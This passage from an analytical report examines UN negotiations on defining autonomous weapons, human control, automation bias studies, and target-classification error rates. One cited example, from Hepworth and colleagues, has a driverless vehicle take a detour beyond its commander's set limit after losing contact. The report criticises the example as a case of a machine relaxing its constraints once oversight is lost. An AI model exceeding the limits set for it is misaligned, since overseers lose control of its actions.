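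**"Operator".** The December draft excluded a system only if a human *operator* intervened. If a drone's operator does nothing after launch but an intelligence analyst at headquarters approves each target, the drone would still count as autonomous on a literal reading, because the analyst doesn't operate it. The June draft referred to a human operating the system, which can include anyone who performs that role, whatever their title. If the adopted text refers simply to intervention by a human, as InfoCom's translation suggests, the analyst's approval is enough to show that the drone did not act by itself on that mission. Under paragraph 25, however, the drone's classification depends on whether it is capable of acting by itself.

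Many delegations, including Brazil, Norway, the Philippines and Switzerland, saw no need for the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists their reasons: humanitarian law doesn't classify weapons by lethality, death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of it, and autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. The chair kept the word but added a paragraph to stop it from narrowing the description. Under the December version, a system still counted if someone could use it without "loss of life", for example to destroy equipment. Without that addition, the makers of the Harpy could have argued that it fell outside the description because it attacks radars and any deaths among their crews are incidental.

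The chair said the adopted subparagraph on effects has to be read together with the opening words, so that the description includes any system with the capability when someone uses it. The reference to force in InfoCom's quotation probably limits what the description covers. It would exclude a chatbot that sends propaganda. It would also exclude a device that jams navigation signals, unless governments regard jamming as force.

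### When people choose the targets

People always decide some things in advance, so the hardest drafting problem was how much they can decide before a weapon stops being autonomous. The December draft stated only that a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". That wording includes the Harpy, but "parameters" could mean anything from "enemy radars" to the exact position and appearance of one tank.

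Under the adopted paragraph, a weapon can still fit the description when people specify a set of potential targets or the characteristics of those targets. A second sentence concerns a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Read together, the two sentences exclude a weapon sent against that formation but include one sent to look for formations of that kind.

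| System | December 2025 draft | Adopted description, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching an area for listed radar types | Included | Included, because people set only the class of target |
| Ship-defence gun with an automatic mode | Included | Included |
| Mini Harpy with an operator approving the strike | Included, because it can attack without approval | Included, for the same reason |
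| Remotely piloted drone with no ability to attack by itself | Excluded | Excluded |
| Drone able to attack only a tank formation that staff have already identified | Unclear, because "parameters" is vague | Excluded |
| Targeting software connected directly to armed drones | Included if they function as one system | Probably included |
| Targeting software that only advises an officer | Excluded | Excluded |
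| Jammer that chooses which signals to disrupt | Unclear, because "engage" is vague | Probably excluded, because it uses no force in the usual sense |

The distinction is sensible, since a commander who has identified a formation has already made the judgement that matters most. It will be hard to apply when the target moves. If a drone loses sight of the formation and finds a similar one an hour later, the software rather than a person has to establish whether these are the same vehicles. A state could also describe a large class as a group, such as "all the vehicles now on this road", and claim that its staff had determined it. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is another borderline case, since the operators had determined the station but apparently not the tanks.

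### Control and human judgement

The report deals separately with whether anyone may lawfully use such a weapon. Robert in den Bosch listed among its contents a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Under this text, an autonomous weapon can therefore be under human control, since otherwise the description would amount to a ban.

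The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it:

- a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human"
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- a bar on the system significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
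- timely deactivation, "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

Some of these measures let people change what happens after launch, while others only make it easier to know in advance what will happen. The fourth allows either. A weapon that destroys itself after twenty minutes would satisfy it, even if nobody could recall the weapon before then. The time limit restricts when the weapon can strike, which may be enough to protect civilians in some settings, but calling it control hides the fact that nobody could stop a mistaken attack.

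The adopted text also changed the word order, from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" clearly modifies "judgement" but not necessarily "control", so a state could argue that technical limits built into the machine provide the control. Perhaps nobody intended this, but The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

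A deeper disagreement is about when people must make their judgement. The ICRC (2026) argues that users must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. It accepts that they can do so only under strict constraints, which limit what might happen.

Sari thinks this puts too much weight on the moment of activation. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that this particular object is the one to be attacked. A Harpy crew can decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, but it can't confirm anything about an individual radar that the weapon hasn't yet found. In Sari's example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the vehicle in front of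 the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. The machine therefore does part of the verification. If the law required people to complete all four parts before launch, he argues, nobody could ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully, which is not what the Red Cross believes.

He sees three possible solutions. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows the attack and removes much of the benefit of autonomy. It can make the legal assessment itself, but current systems can't assess proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilian harm is possible, which makes the weapon less useful.

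Sari is right that a general judgement about a class of object is not a judgement about each member of it, but how far his view differs from the Red Cross's depends on the setting. On an empty stretch of sea, the crew of a missile-defence gun may know enough about anything that could fly at the ship at high speed that judging in advance is nearly as good as judging later. In a town, an advance judgement would be much worse, and the strict limits the Red Cross wants might leave the operator with no lawful way to use the weapon.

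### Understanding a weapon's use and effects

Unlike the French, Chinese and NATO definitions, paragraph 25 does not make uncertainty part of autonomy. A weapon can be autonomous whether or not it behaves as its crew expects. Certainty becomes relevant when someone wants to use the weapon. The December draft stated this most plainly, prohibiting the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Because this test depends on the circumstances, the same weapon could pass it in a desert but fail it in a city.

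The adopted report also requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report's measures to reduce risk rest on this requirement. The December draft had asked states to ensure that these things "are understood", through testing, realistic simulation and training. As the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records, he explained the change on 3 September by saying that understanding itself is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure that it is possible.

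The two versions impose different duties. Under the first, a state fails in its duty if it sends out an operator who doesn't understand the weapon. Under the second, it can meet the wording by fielding a weapon that a properly trained operator could understand, even if the operator it sends does not. Existing duties on commanders probably cover part of this gap.

The requirement also concerns use and effects, not the reasons for a machine's behaviour. After thousands of trials, engineers may know how often a neural network makes mistakes in snow, even if they cannot explain why it classified one image as a tank. According to Sari, the June draft also required the weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed the references to all four qualities, as well as those to ethical considerations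 and to design and development.

Losing some of these words matters more than losing others. The text still implies some predictability, because nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee at all. The loss of reliability is greater. An operator may know that a drone hits the wrong vehicle in one attack out of ten, but knowing this doesn't make the drone more reliable. Investigators need traceability after an attack to establish what the weapon did and on what data, and an expectation formed beforehand can't help them do that. Other rules may still make an unreliable weapon unlawful in a given attack, but the text no longer contains a technical standard that a buyer or reviewer could use to test it.

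### What Türkiye, Russia and Austria made of the text

Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of understandings, which its delegate read out before the adoption. Türkiye holds that the report creates no new legal obligations, and that the word "must" in it only restates duties a state already has. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons. It also stated that control and human judgement are not new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It reads the clause on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act by itself, including to navigate and to protect itself, within limits that a person authorised earlier.

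Russia welcomed the report but told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control an important means of complying with the law, but said states should decide its form for themselves. That reservation makes the requirement much weaker than it seems. If each state chooses the form of control, two armies can use the same weapon in the same way, one with a person ready to stop it and one without, and both can claim to comply.

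Austria's delegate, by contrast, said the result fell well below expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. One of these paragraphs, from the December draft, would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria still regarded the report as a solid basis for negotiating a treaty and argued that another round of discussion without that aim would resolve nothing.

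Austria and Turkey could both accept the description because it carries no consequences by itself. They disagreed about what consequences should follow for weapons that fit it.

### The review conference in November

The group had asked the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. Support for a treaty had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia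 and Israel opposed binding rules, and under the consensus rule one objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, and that the final talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegates would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

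Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate. Nakamitsu's view is partly justified, since the earlier mandate was only for elements and the new one is for an instrument. But the states that opposed binding rules made no concessions, and they can block the group's recommendation in 2028 as easily as they blocked the proposal in 2026.

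These accounts of the conference mention the new mandate but not whether delegates endorsed the September elements, so anyone relying on them as agreed text should check the conference's final document. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the next two years would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The description could also change. Paragraph 25 is without prejudice to future understandings, and the December draft mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which would allow a government to accept the definition now and seek exemptions for its own weapons later.

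## Assessing how much control people have over a weapon

The report that the UN experts adopted requires control over autonomous weapons but does not say how to check for it. Since different people determine different parts of an attack, an assessor can divide the weapon's life into stages and ask at each stage who can decide what, what information they have, how much time they have, and whether their decision takes effect.

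### Five stages of control

The stages are design, mission planning, activation, supervision and abort. The table applies the questions to a warship's missile-defence gun in its automatic mode. *Bounded Autonomy*, by the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen, describes how operators of such guns set limits, such as the speeds and angles of approach that make an object a target. They then supervise the gun and can physically disable it if it no longer responds to their commands.

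| Stage | Who decides what | Information | Time | Does the decision take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and testers decide what the gun can recognise and how a crew can stop it | Test results and intelligence on enemy missiles | Years | Yes, in every gun, mistakes included |
| Mission planning | Commanders and operators set the speeds, angles and sectors in which the gun may fire | Expected threats, and the civilian and friendly traffic nearby | Hours or days | Yes, even if the traffic turns out to be different |
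| Activation | An officer switches on the automatic mode | The current radar picture | Minutes, or seconds in a surprise attack | Yes, at once |
| Supervision | An operator watches for objects that the gun should leave alone | A display that relies on the same radar as the gun | Seconds per object | Only if the operator notices the mistake in time |
| Abort | The operator orders the gun to stop | The same display | A second or two | It prevents further firing but can't recall shells in the air |

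The people who design the gun and plan its use have plenty of time but know only what kinds of object it may meet. The operator can see the particular object but has little time to think. Most of the control over this gun therefore comes from decisions people make before any missile appears, and those decisions also constrain the crew later. Schraagen points out that the gun will destroy a friendly object if it falls within the limits the operators set.

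People can also exercise control at the design stage by refusing to field a weapon. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the LOCAAS, an American weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or flew longer. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, notes that a data link could have solved the problem. It would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

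Several people often share control over a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compare three kinds of air strike. Against a fixed target, lawyers, staff and commanders may choose the target in advance, and the pilot only carries out the attack. If a threat appears during the mission, the pilot may have to decide alone and quickly. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground may make the main decision. Schraagen adds that targeting can involve hundreds of people over several months. An assessor should find out whether information reaches the people who can act on it. For example, an analyst may know that the intelligence is a week old while the pilot can see a crowd in the street, but neither can tell the other.

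The last question, whether a decision takes effect, is easy to overlook when a weapon has an abort button. The button works only if the signal reaches the weapon before impact and the weapon then aborts the attack. An enemy who jams the radio link removes the operator's power to stop the weapon without changing anything on the console. An assessor should therefore ask what the weapon does when it loses the link, and whether anyone has tested this under jamming.

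### Levels of automation

Engineers often grade automation with a single number. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the best-known scale in 1978, and the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

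A weapon that allows two minutes for a veto and one that allows two seconds are both at level 6, although only the first gives most people a real chance to veto. The level also doesn't show which task the machine performs. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Targeting software may do nearly all the analysis while an officer takes the final step. Averaging the levels for those two tasks would suggest shared control, even though the officer depends on the software for everything they know about the target.

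Even separate levels, like loop terms such as "human in the loop", describe only how work is divided between the machine and its operator. Both omit the people who designed the weapon, chose the area and set the time limit. A loitering munition that searches an empty valley for ten minutes gets the same classification as one that searches the edge of a town for six hours.

### Rival accounts of sufficient control

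Answering the four questions shows how much control people have over a weapon, but not how much they should have. Much of the debate about that uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre find that people use it in two ways. Some treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing law. Others treat it as a requirement beyond existing law, so a weapon could comply with every rule on distinction and proportionality and still be unacceptable.

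An example that Horowitz and Scharre take from earlier writers explains what "meaningful" is supposed to exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control has three essential components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
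- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that what they do is lawful
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively

Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts. In 2014 ICRAC demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked full awareness since the catapult and that nobody could ever recall a thrown rock. They argue that if such control has hardly ever existed in war, its absence can't be what is new about autonomous weapons.

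An abort requirement can't apply to every weapon. A thrown rock can't be stopped, but it lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed, so very little can change in between. A munition that searches for six hours gives civilians time to arrive and enemy soldiers time to surrender. One could reasonably require a way to stop a weapon only when it stays active long enough for the facts behind the original decision to change.

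Horowitz and Scharre also hold that people have effective control over a fire-and-forget missile because trained operators understand how it will behave. In this report's terms, that understanding is largely certainty. It lets operators determine the missile's target in advance, which is part of control, but they cannot change the target after launch.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Work, the directive does not require that a person always be able to approve or stop an attack, though some readers think it does. It sets general policies and a process in which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy. Besides testing and training, it calls for clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and for weapons that finish an attack within the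 time the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or request further instructions. These rules constrain the department, but it also decides what level of judgment is appropriate for the weapons it wants.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, takes a more practical approach. It divides measures of control into limits on the weapon, such as its types of target and how long it operates; controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area; and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. An old American naval mine, the CAPTOR, shows how one kind of control can substitute for another. Work describes it as a torpedo moored in deep water that listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and attacked without further human action.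 No civilian objects operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The limits on target and environment were so strong that human supervision would have added little control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). **Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If commanders want to spare soldiers who surrender, a weapon that can't recognise surrender fails this condition, even if an operator is watching it. **Tracing** requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both its abilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. On this account, a weapon that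 meets both conditions can be under control even when nobody is able to intervene. Tracking is difficult to test, however, because someone would have to vary the facts in many trials (hands raised, weapon dropped, white flag in poor light) and check whether the weapon's behaviour changed whenever a commander would want it to.

### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command. Their model is mission command, a military tradition in which commanders state an operation's purpose and limits and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would receive its orders in the same way. They object that control requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that waiting for human approval loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They also think control poorly matches how armed forces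 assign responsibility.

These objections partly depend on a strict definition of meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues describe it as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which is close to ICRAC's standard. But Horowitz and Scharre already accept weapons that nobody can recall, so the argument against requiring a constant link doesn't apply to their version of control.

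Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the quality that mission command expects of a good subordinate.

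The detour seems sensible, but the example is less reassuring if the vehicle is a weapon. The commander could approve the detour afterwards because the vehicle could still turn round. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a commander could only learn afterwards that a weapon had exceeded its limits. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that people may be unable to predict a machine's actions in every situation, and propose to shape its decisions through constraints instead. An operator would then rely on the constraints, with less control over individual actions and less certainty about them. But in their example, the machine relaxes one of those constraints as soon as it loses contact.

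| Account | Must someone be able to stop the attack? | What must people know? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | Yes, rapidly | The full situation in the target area |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | No | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful |
| US directive | No | Enough for an "appropriate" level of judgment |
| SIPRI and the Red Cross (2020) | It depends on the other limits and the setting | Enough to set suitable limits |
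| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) | No, if the weapon meets both conditions | At least one person must understand its abilities and their own responsibility |
| Hepworth and colleagues (2026) | Not at every moment | The weapon's tested limits, and what the commander wants |

These accounts would judge the same Harpy attack differently. Suppose a crew launches the munition into an area where it expects several enemy radars, all far from civilians. An hour later the enemy parks one beside a hospital, and the Harpy attacks it. For ICRAC, control was inadequate from the start because nobody could call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre could find it sufficient if the crew made an informed decision at launch and had good reason to expect the radars to stay away from civilians. The tracking condition fails because the Harpy responds to radar signals but cannot take the hospital into account.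 SIPRI and the Red Cross would ask why the crew let the Harpy search for an hour if the radars were mobile.

That last question seems the most useful, because an answer could change how people use the weapon. With a ten-minute limit, the crew's information would have been much less likely to go out of date. The accounts also differ on who is accountable for the attack. Hepworth and colleagues want to ensure accountability at the level of the military unit, whereas tracing requires at least one particular person who understood the weapon. A unit may have good procedures even though nobody in it understands the weapon.

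### A time budget for twelve missiles

Most of these accounts want people to make informed decisions, and such decisions take time. Suppose that a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, and that the crew must respond before it comes within 6 km. The missile covers those 9 km in 30 seconds. If twelve missiles arrive together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has 2.5 seconds for each. The general formula is

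time per missile = (detection distance − latest distance for a response) ÷ (speed × number of missiles).

The officer would have less than 2.5 seconds per missile in practice, because the radar needs time to establish what it has detected and the ship's weapons need time to aim. If these steps take six seconds altogether, the officer has two seconds per missile. Against missiles flying at 900 metres per second, the total time falls to ten seconds, or less than one second per missile, even without those delays.

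In two seconds, the officer can press a button but can't compare an object's height and course with known airline routes or ask another ship what its radar shows. The officer will therefore approve whatever the computer has labelled a missile. The ship's log will record twelve human approvals, but the officer's control is only nominal, a formal power to decide with no practical means of deciding differently. A veto would be no better, since the ship would fire at the next few objects while the officer was still working out what the first one was. An assessor can test for nominal control by supposing that one of the twelve objects is an airliner and asking how the officer would find out.

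The officer could get more time in several ways. A radar that detects the missiles at 30 km would give the officer 80 seconds, or almost seven per missile. Three officers sharing the work would have 7.5 seconds for each missile, although they might all rely on the same mistaken display. The officer could also spend 30 seconds on a single decision about the whole group. Or the captain could switch on the automatic mode as soon as an attack seems likely, leaving the officer free to watch for anything that would make firing a mistake, such as a friendly aircraft entering the area. This last arrangement is more automated than twelve separate approvals, but it probably gives people more control over what the ship shoots down.

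*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who supervise drones while flying their own aircraft. If a drone quickly sends a list of targets to choose from, a busy pilot may not notice that the software has wrongly included a civilian aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq War, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, in separate incidents. Three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. It describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automatic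 settings made the accidents more likely.

In principle, people had considerable control over the Patriot. Work classes it as a weapon that operators supervise and can override, and says crews can quickly return it to human control. He adds that this is especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the area it defends, as they were in 2003.

The failures occurred at more than one stage. Engineers had built an identification system that could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and the units normally used the automatic settings. A supervisor could still have intervened, but only by doubting the system that supplied much of the information. Requiring the crew to approve each launch might not have saved the aircraft, because the crew would have seen the same false identification. They needed information from another source, such as a neighbouring unit's radar or an up-to-date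 list of friendly flights, and enough time to check it.

### Experiments on automation bias

People sometimes rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Keeping a person involved therefore does not necessarily prevent either error.

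Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by visible features. They practised five times with feedback and then classified ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. After most of their answers, they received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The instructions described this adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

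Participants changed their answers in 23% of the cases where they received a suggestion. They followed well-tested advisers more often than those still in testing. Among well-tested advisers they preferred the human analyst to the AI, but among those still in testing they preferred the AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

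These results show how much advice influences people, but are much weaker evidence of whether it misleads them. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the adviser properly, but the main measure counts this the same as a mistake. The task was also very hard for most people. They averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, barely better than chance, and it is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested adviser.

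Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad and looked at the easier questions, where participants could check the answer themselves. In trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for well-tested advisers as for those still in testing.

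Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also did much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but it rests on only 20 such mistakes by cadets. The cadets were not yet officers and did not face a real attack.

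In both groups, about 45% of trials counted as rejections of correct advice, but this figure probably overstates how often people rejected the AI's advice out of distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect for all the easier questions with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

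Other experiments suggest that training and experience only partly protect people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. An operator who has watched a weapon perform correctly for months may also accept its mistakes.

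*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments that simulated decisions to kill. Participants received random feedback from an AI, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying someone as an enemy. Bad advice may therefore be more likely to stop people from attacking than to make them attack, though a simulation is limited evidence for what soldiers would do.

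Tiredness matters too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports on people who searched for undersea threats, with and without a system that pointed out possible targets. The system didn't improve their performance when they were alert, and when they were tired they became more confident in their false alarms. An assessor who watches a well-rested crew may therefore overestimate how well it supervises a weapon when tired.

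### The Lavender target lists

Automation bias is also a concern when software recommends targets and officers make the final decision. The Israeli army has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and help recommend targets. Press reports in 2024 claimed that officers had only seconds to consider a name before a strike. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence rather than a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

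Kahn and colleagues believe the initial reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss this in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, so their view doesn't settle what individual officers did.

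The two accounts place control at different stages. If officers had only seconds to decide, their approval was nominal, like that of the officer facing twelve missiles, though nobody had to decide so quickly to survive. If commanders chose how confident the system had to be, they exercised real control during planning, and that choice largely determined how many people would be listed by mistake. As a hypothetical example, suppose a threshold produces 1,000 names, 90% of them correct. Whoever accepts that threshold also accepts about 100 wrong names unless a later check removes them. Even an officer who spends an hour on each name may miss the errors if all the available information comes from the data that produced the list.

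Records can show whether such a check works. An investigator would need to know how long the officers spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected, what other information they consulted, and whether rejecting a recommendation prevented the strike. If later evidence shows that 100 of the 1,000 names were wrong and the officers rejected only five, they must have approved at least 95 of the wrong ones. But a low rejection rate alone proves little, because the recommendations may have been good, and in a war it may take years to learn which ones were wrong. The organisers of an exercise can find out sooner by planting false targets among the real ones and counting how many the officers catch. The officers shouldn't know when this is happening, since people who expect a test are likely to check more carefully.

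## Assessing how certain operators can be about what a weapon will do

Even an officer who has the time to check a target and the power to refuse it may be wrong about what the weapon will hit. Suppose a crew launches a munition that searches a rural district for an hour and attacks the first military vehicle its software recognises. The crew can be nearly sure of some parts of the result and know almost nothing about others.

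| Certain of what? | What the crew expects | How the crew could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | A military vehicle | The software mistakes a farm lorry for an army one |
| Individual target | One of perhaps twenty vehicles, but nobody knows which | The munition finds a military ambulance first, which the law protects |
| Time | Some time in the next hour | The timer fails and the search continues |
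| Place | Somewhere in the district | Jamming disrupts navigation and the munition crosses the boundary |
| Side effects | A blast of known size in open country | The vehicle is next to a school |

The ICRC says this uncertainty arises because autonomous weapons strike when their sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The crew therefore can't know which vehicle the munition will hit. But the crew chose the district and the hour, and if those limits hold, it can be fairly certain that the munition won't hit anything outside that district or hour.

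The crew needs different kinds of certainty for different legal duties. Distinction is mainly about the target, so the crew has to know that the munition will pick out military vehicles. To judge proportionality, the crew also has to know what will be near the vehicle when the munition strikes, and being sure that the target is a tank doesn't help with that.

Certainty about the kind of target also lasts longer for some objects than for others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, so they are much less likely to become protected objects before a strike. The ICRC therefore asked the UN experts in August 2026 to restore a provision from earlier drafts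 that restricted autonomous weapons to such objectives. The restriction would make operators more certain about the kind of target but not about side effects, since a tank can stop next to a school.

How precise an expectation is does not depend on how well founded it is. "It will hit something in the district within the hour" may be well founded, but it does not tell the crew whether the weapon will hit a school there. "It will hit the lorry at the crossroads at noon" is precise, but may be only a guess. A crew that has watched twenty successful launches over a desert may feel sure about the next launch over a town, although nothing it saw in the desert supports this. An assessor should therefore ask what evidence the crew has from conditions like the present ones, and give little weight to how confident the crew feels.

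### The same classifier in two districts

Suppose the munition's software flags 95% of the military vehicles it sees and, by mistake, 2% of all other vehicles. These figures sound good, but they don't tell the crew how likely it is that a flagged vehicle is military. That also depends on how many vehicles of each sort are in the district:

share of flagged vehicles that are military = (0.95 × military vehicles) ÷ (0.95 × military vehicles + 0.02 × other vehicles).

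| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged by mistake | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

If the munition meets vehicles in a random order and attacks the first one it flags, the crew in the first district can be only about 50% sure that it will attack a military vehicle. In the district with 500 military vehicles, the crew can be 98% sure, even though the weapon and the crew's control over it are the same.

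After years of careful testing, the crew in the first district may know the error rates exactly and still have no idea whether the next attack will hit a soldier or a farmer. Conversely, a crew that fires a barely tested missile at a warship on an otherwise empty sea doesn't know how often the missile fails, but can be quite sure that it will hit the warship or nothing.

A better classifier would help, but for 95% of the flagged vehicles in the first district to be military, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Adding a second sensor might achieve this more easily. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 98% of the vehicles flagged by both would be military. But two sensors often make the same mistakes. A farm lorry that resembles an army lorry on camera may also have a similar engine, and therefore a similar heat signature.

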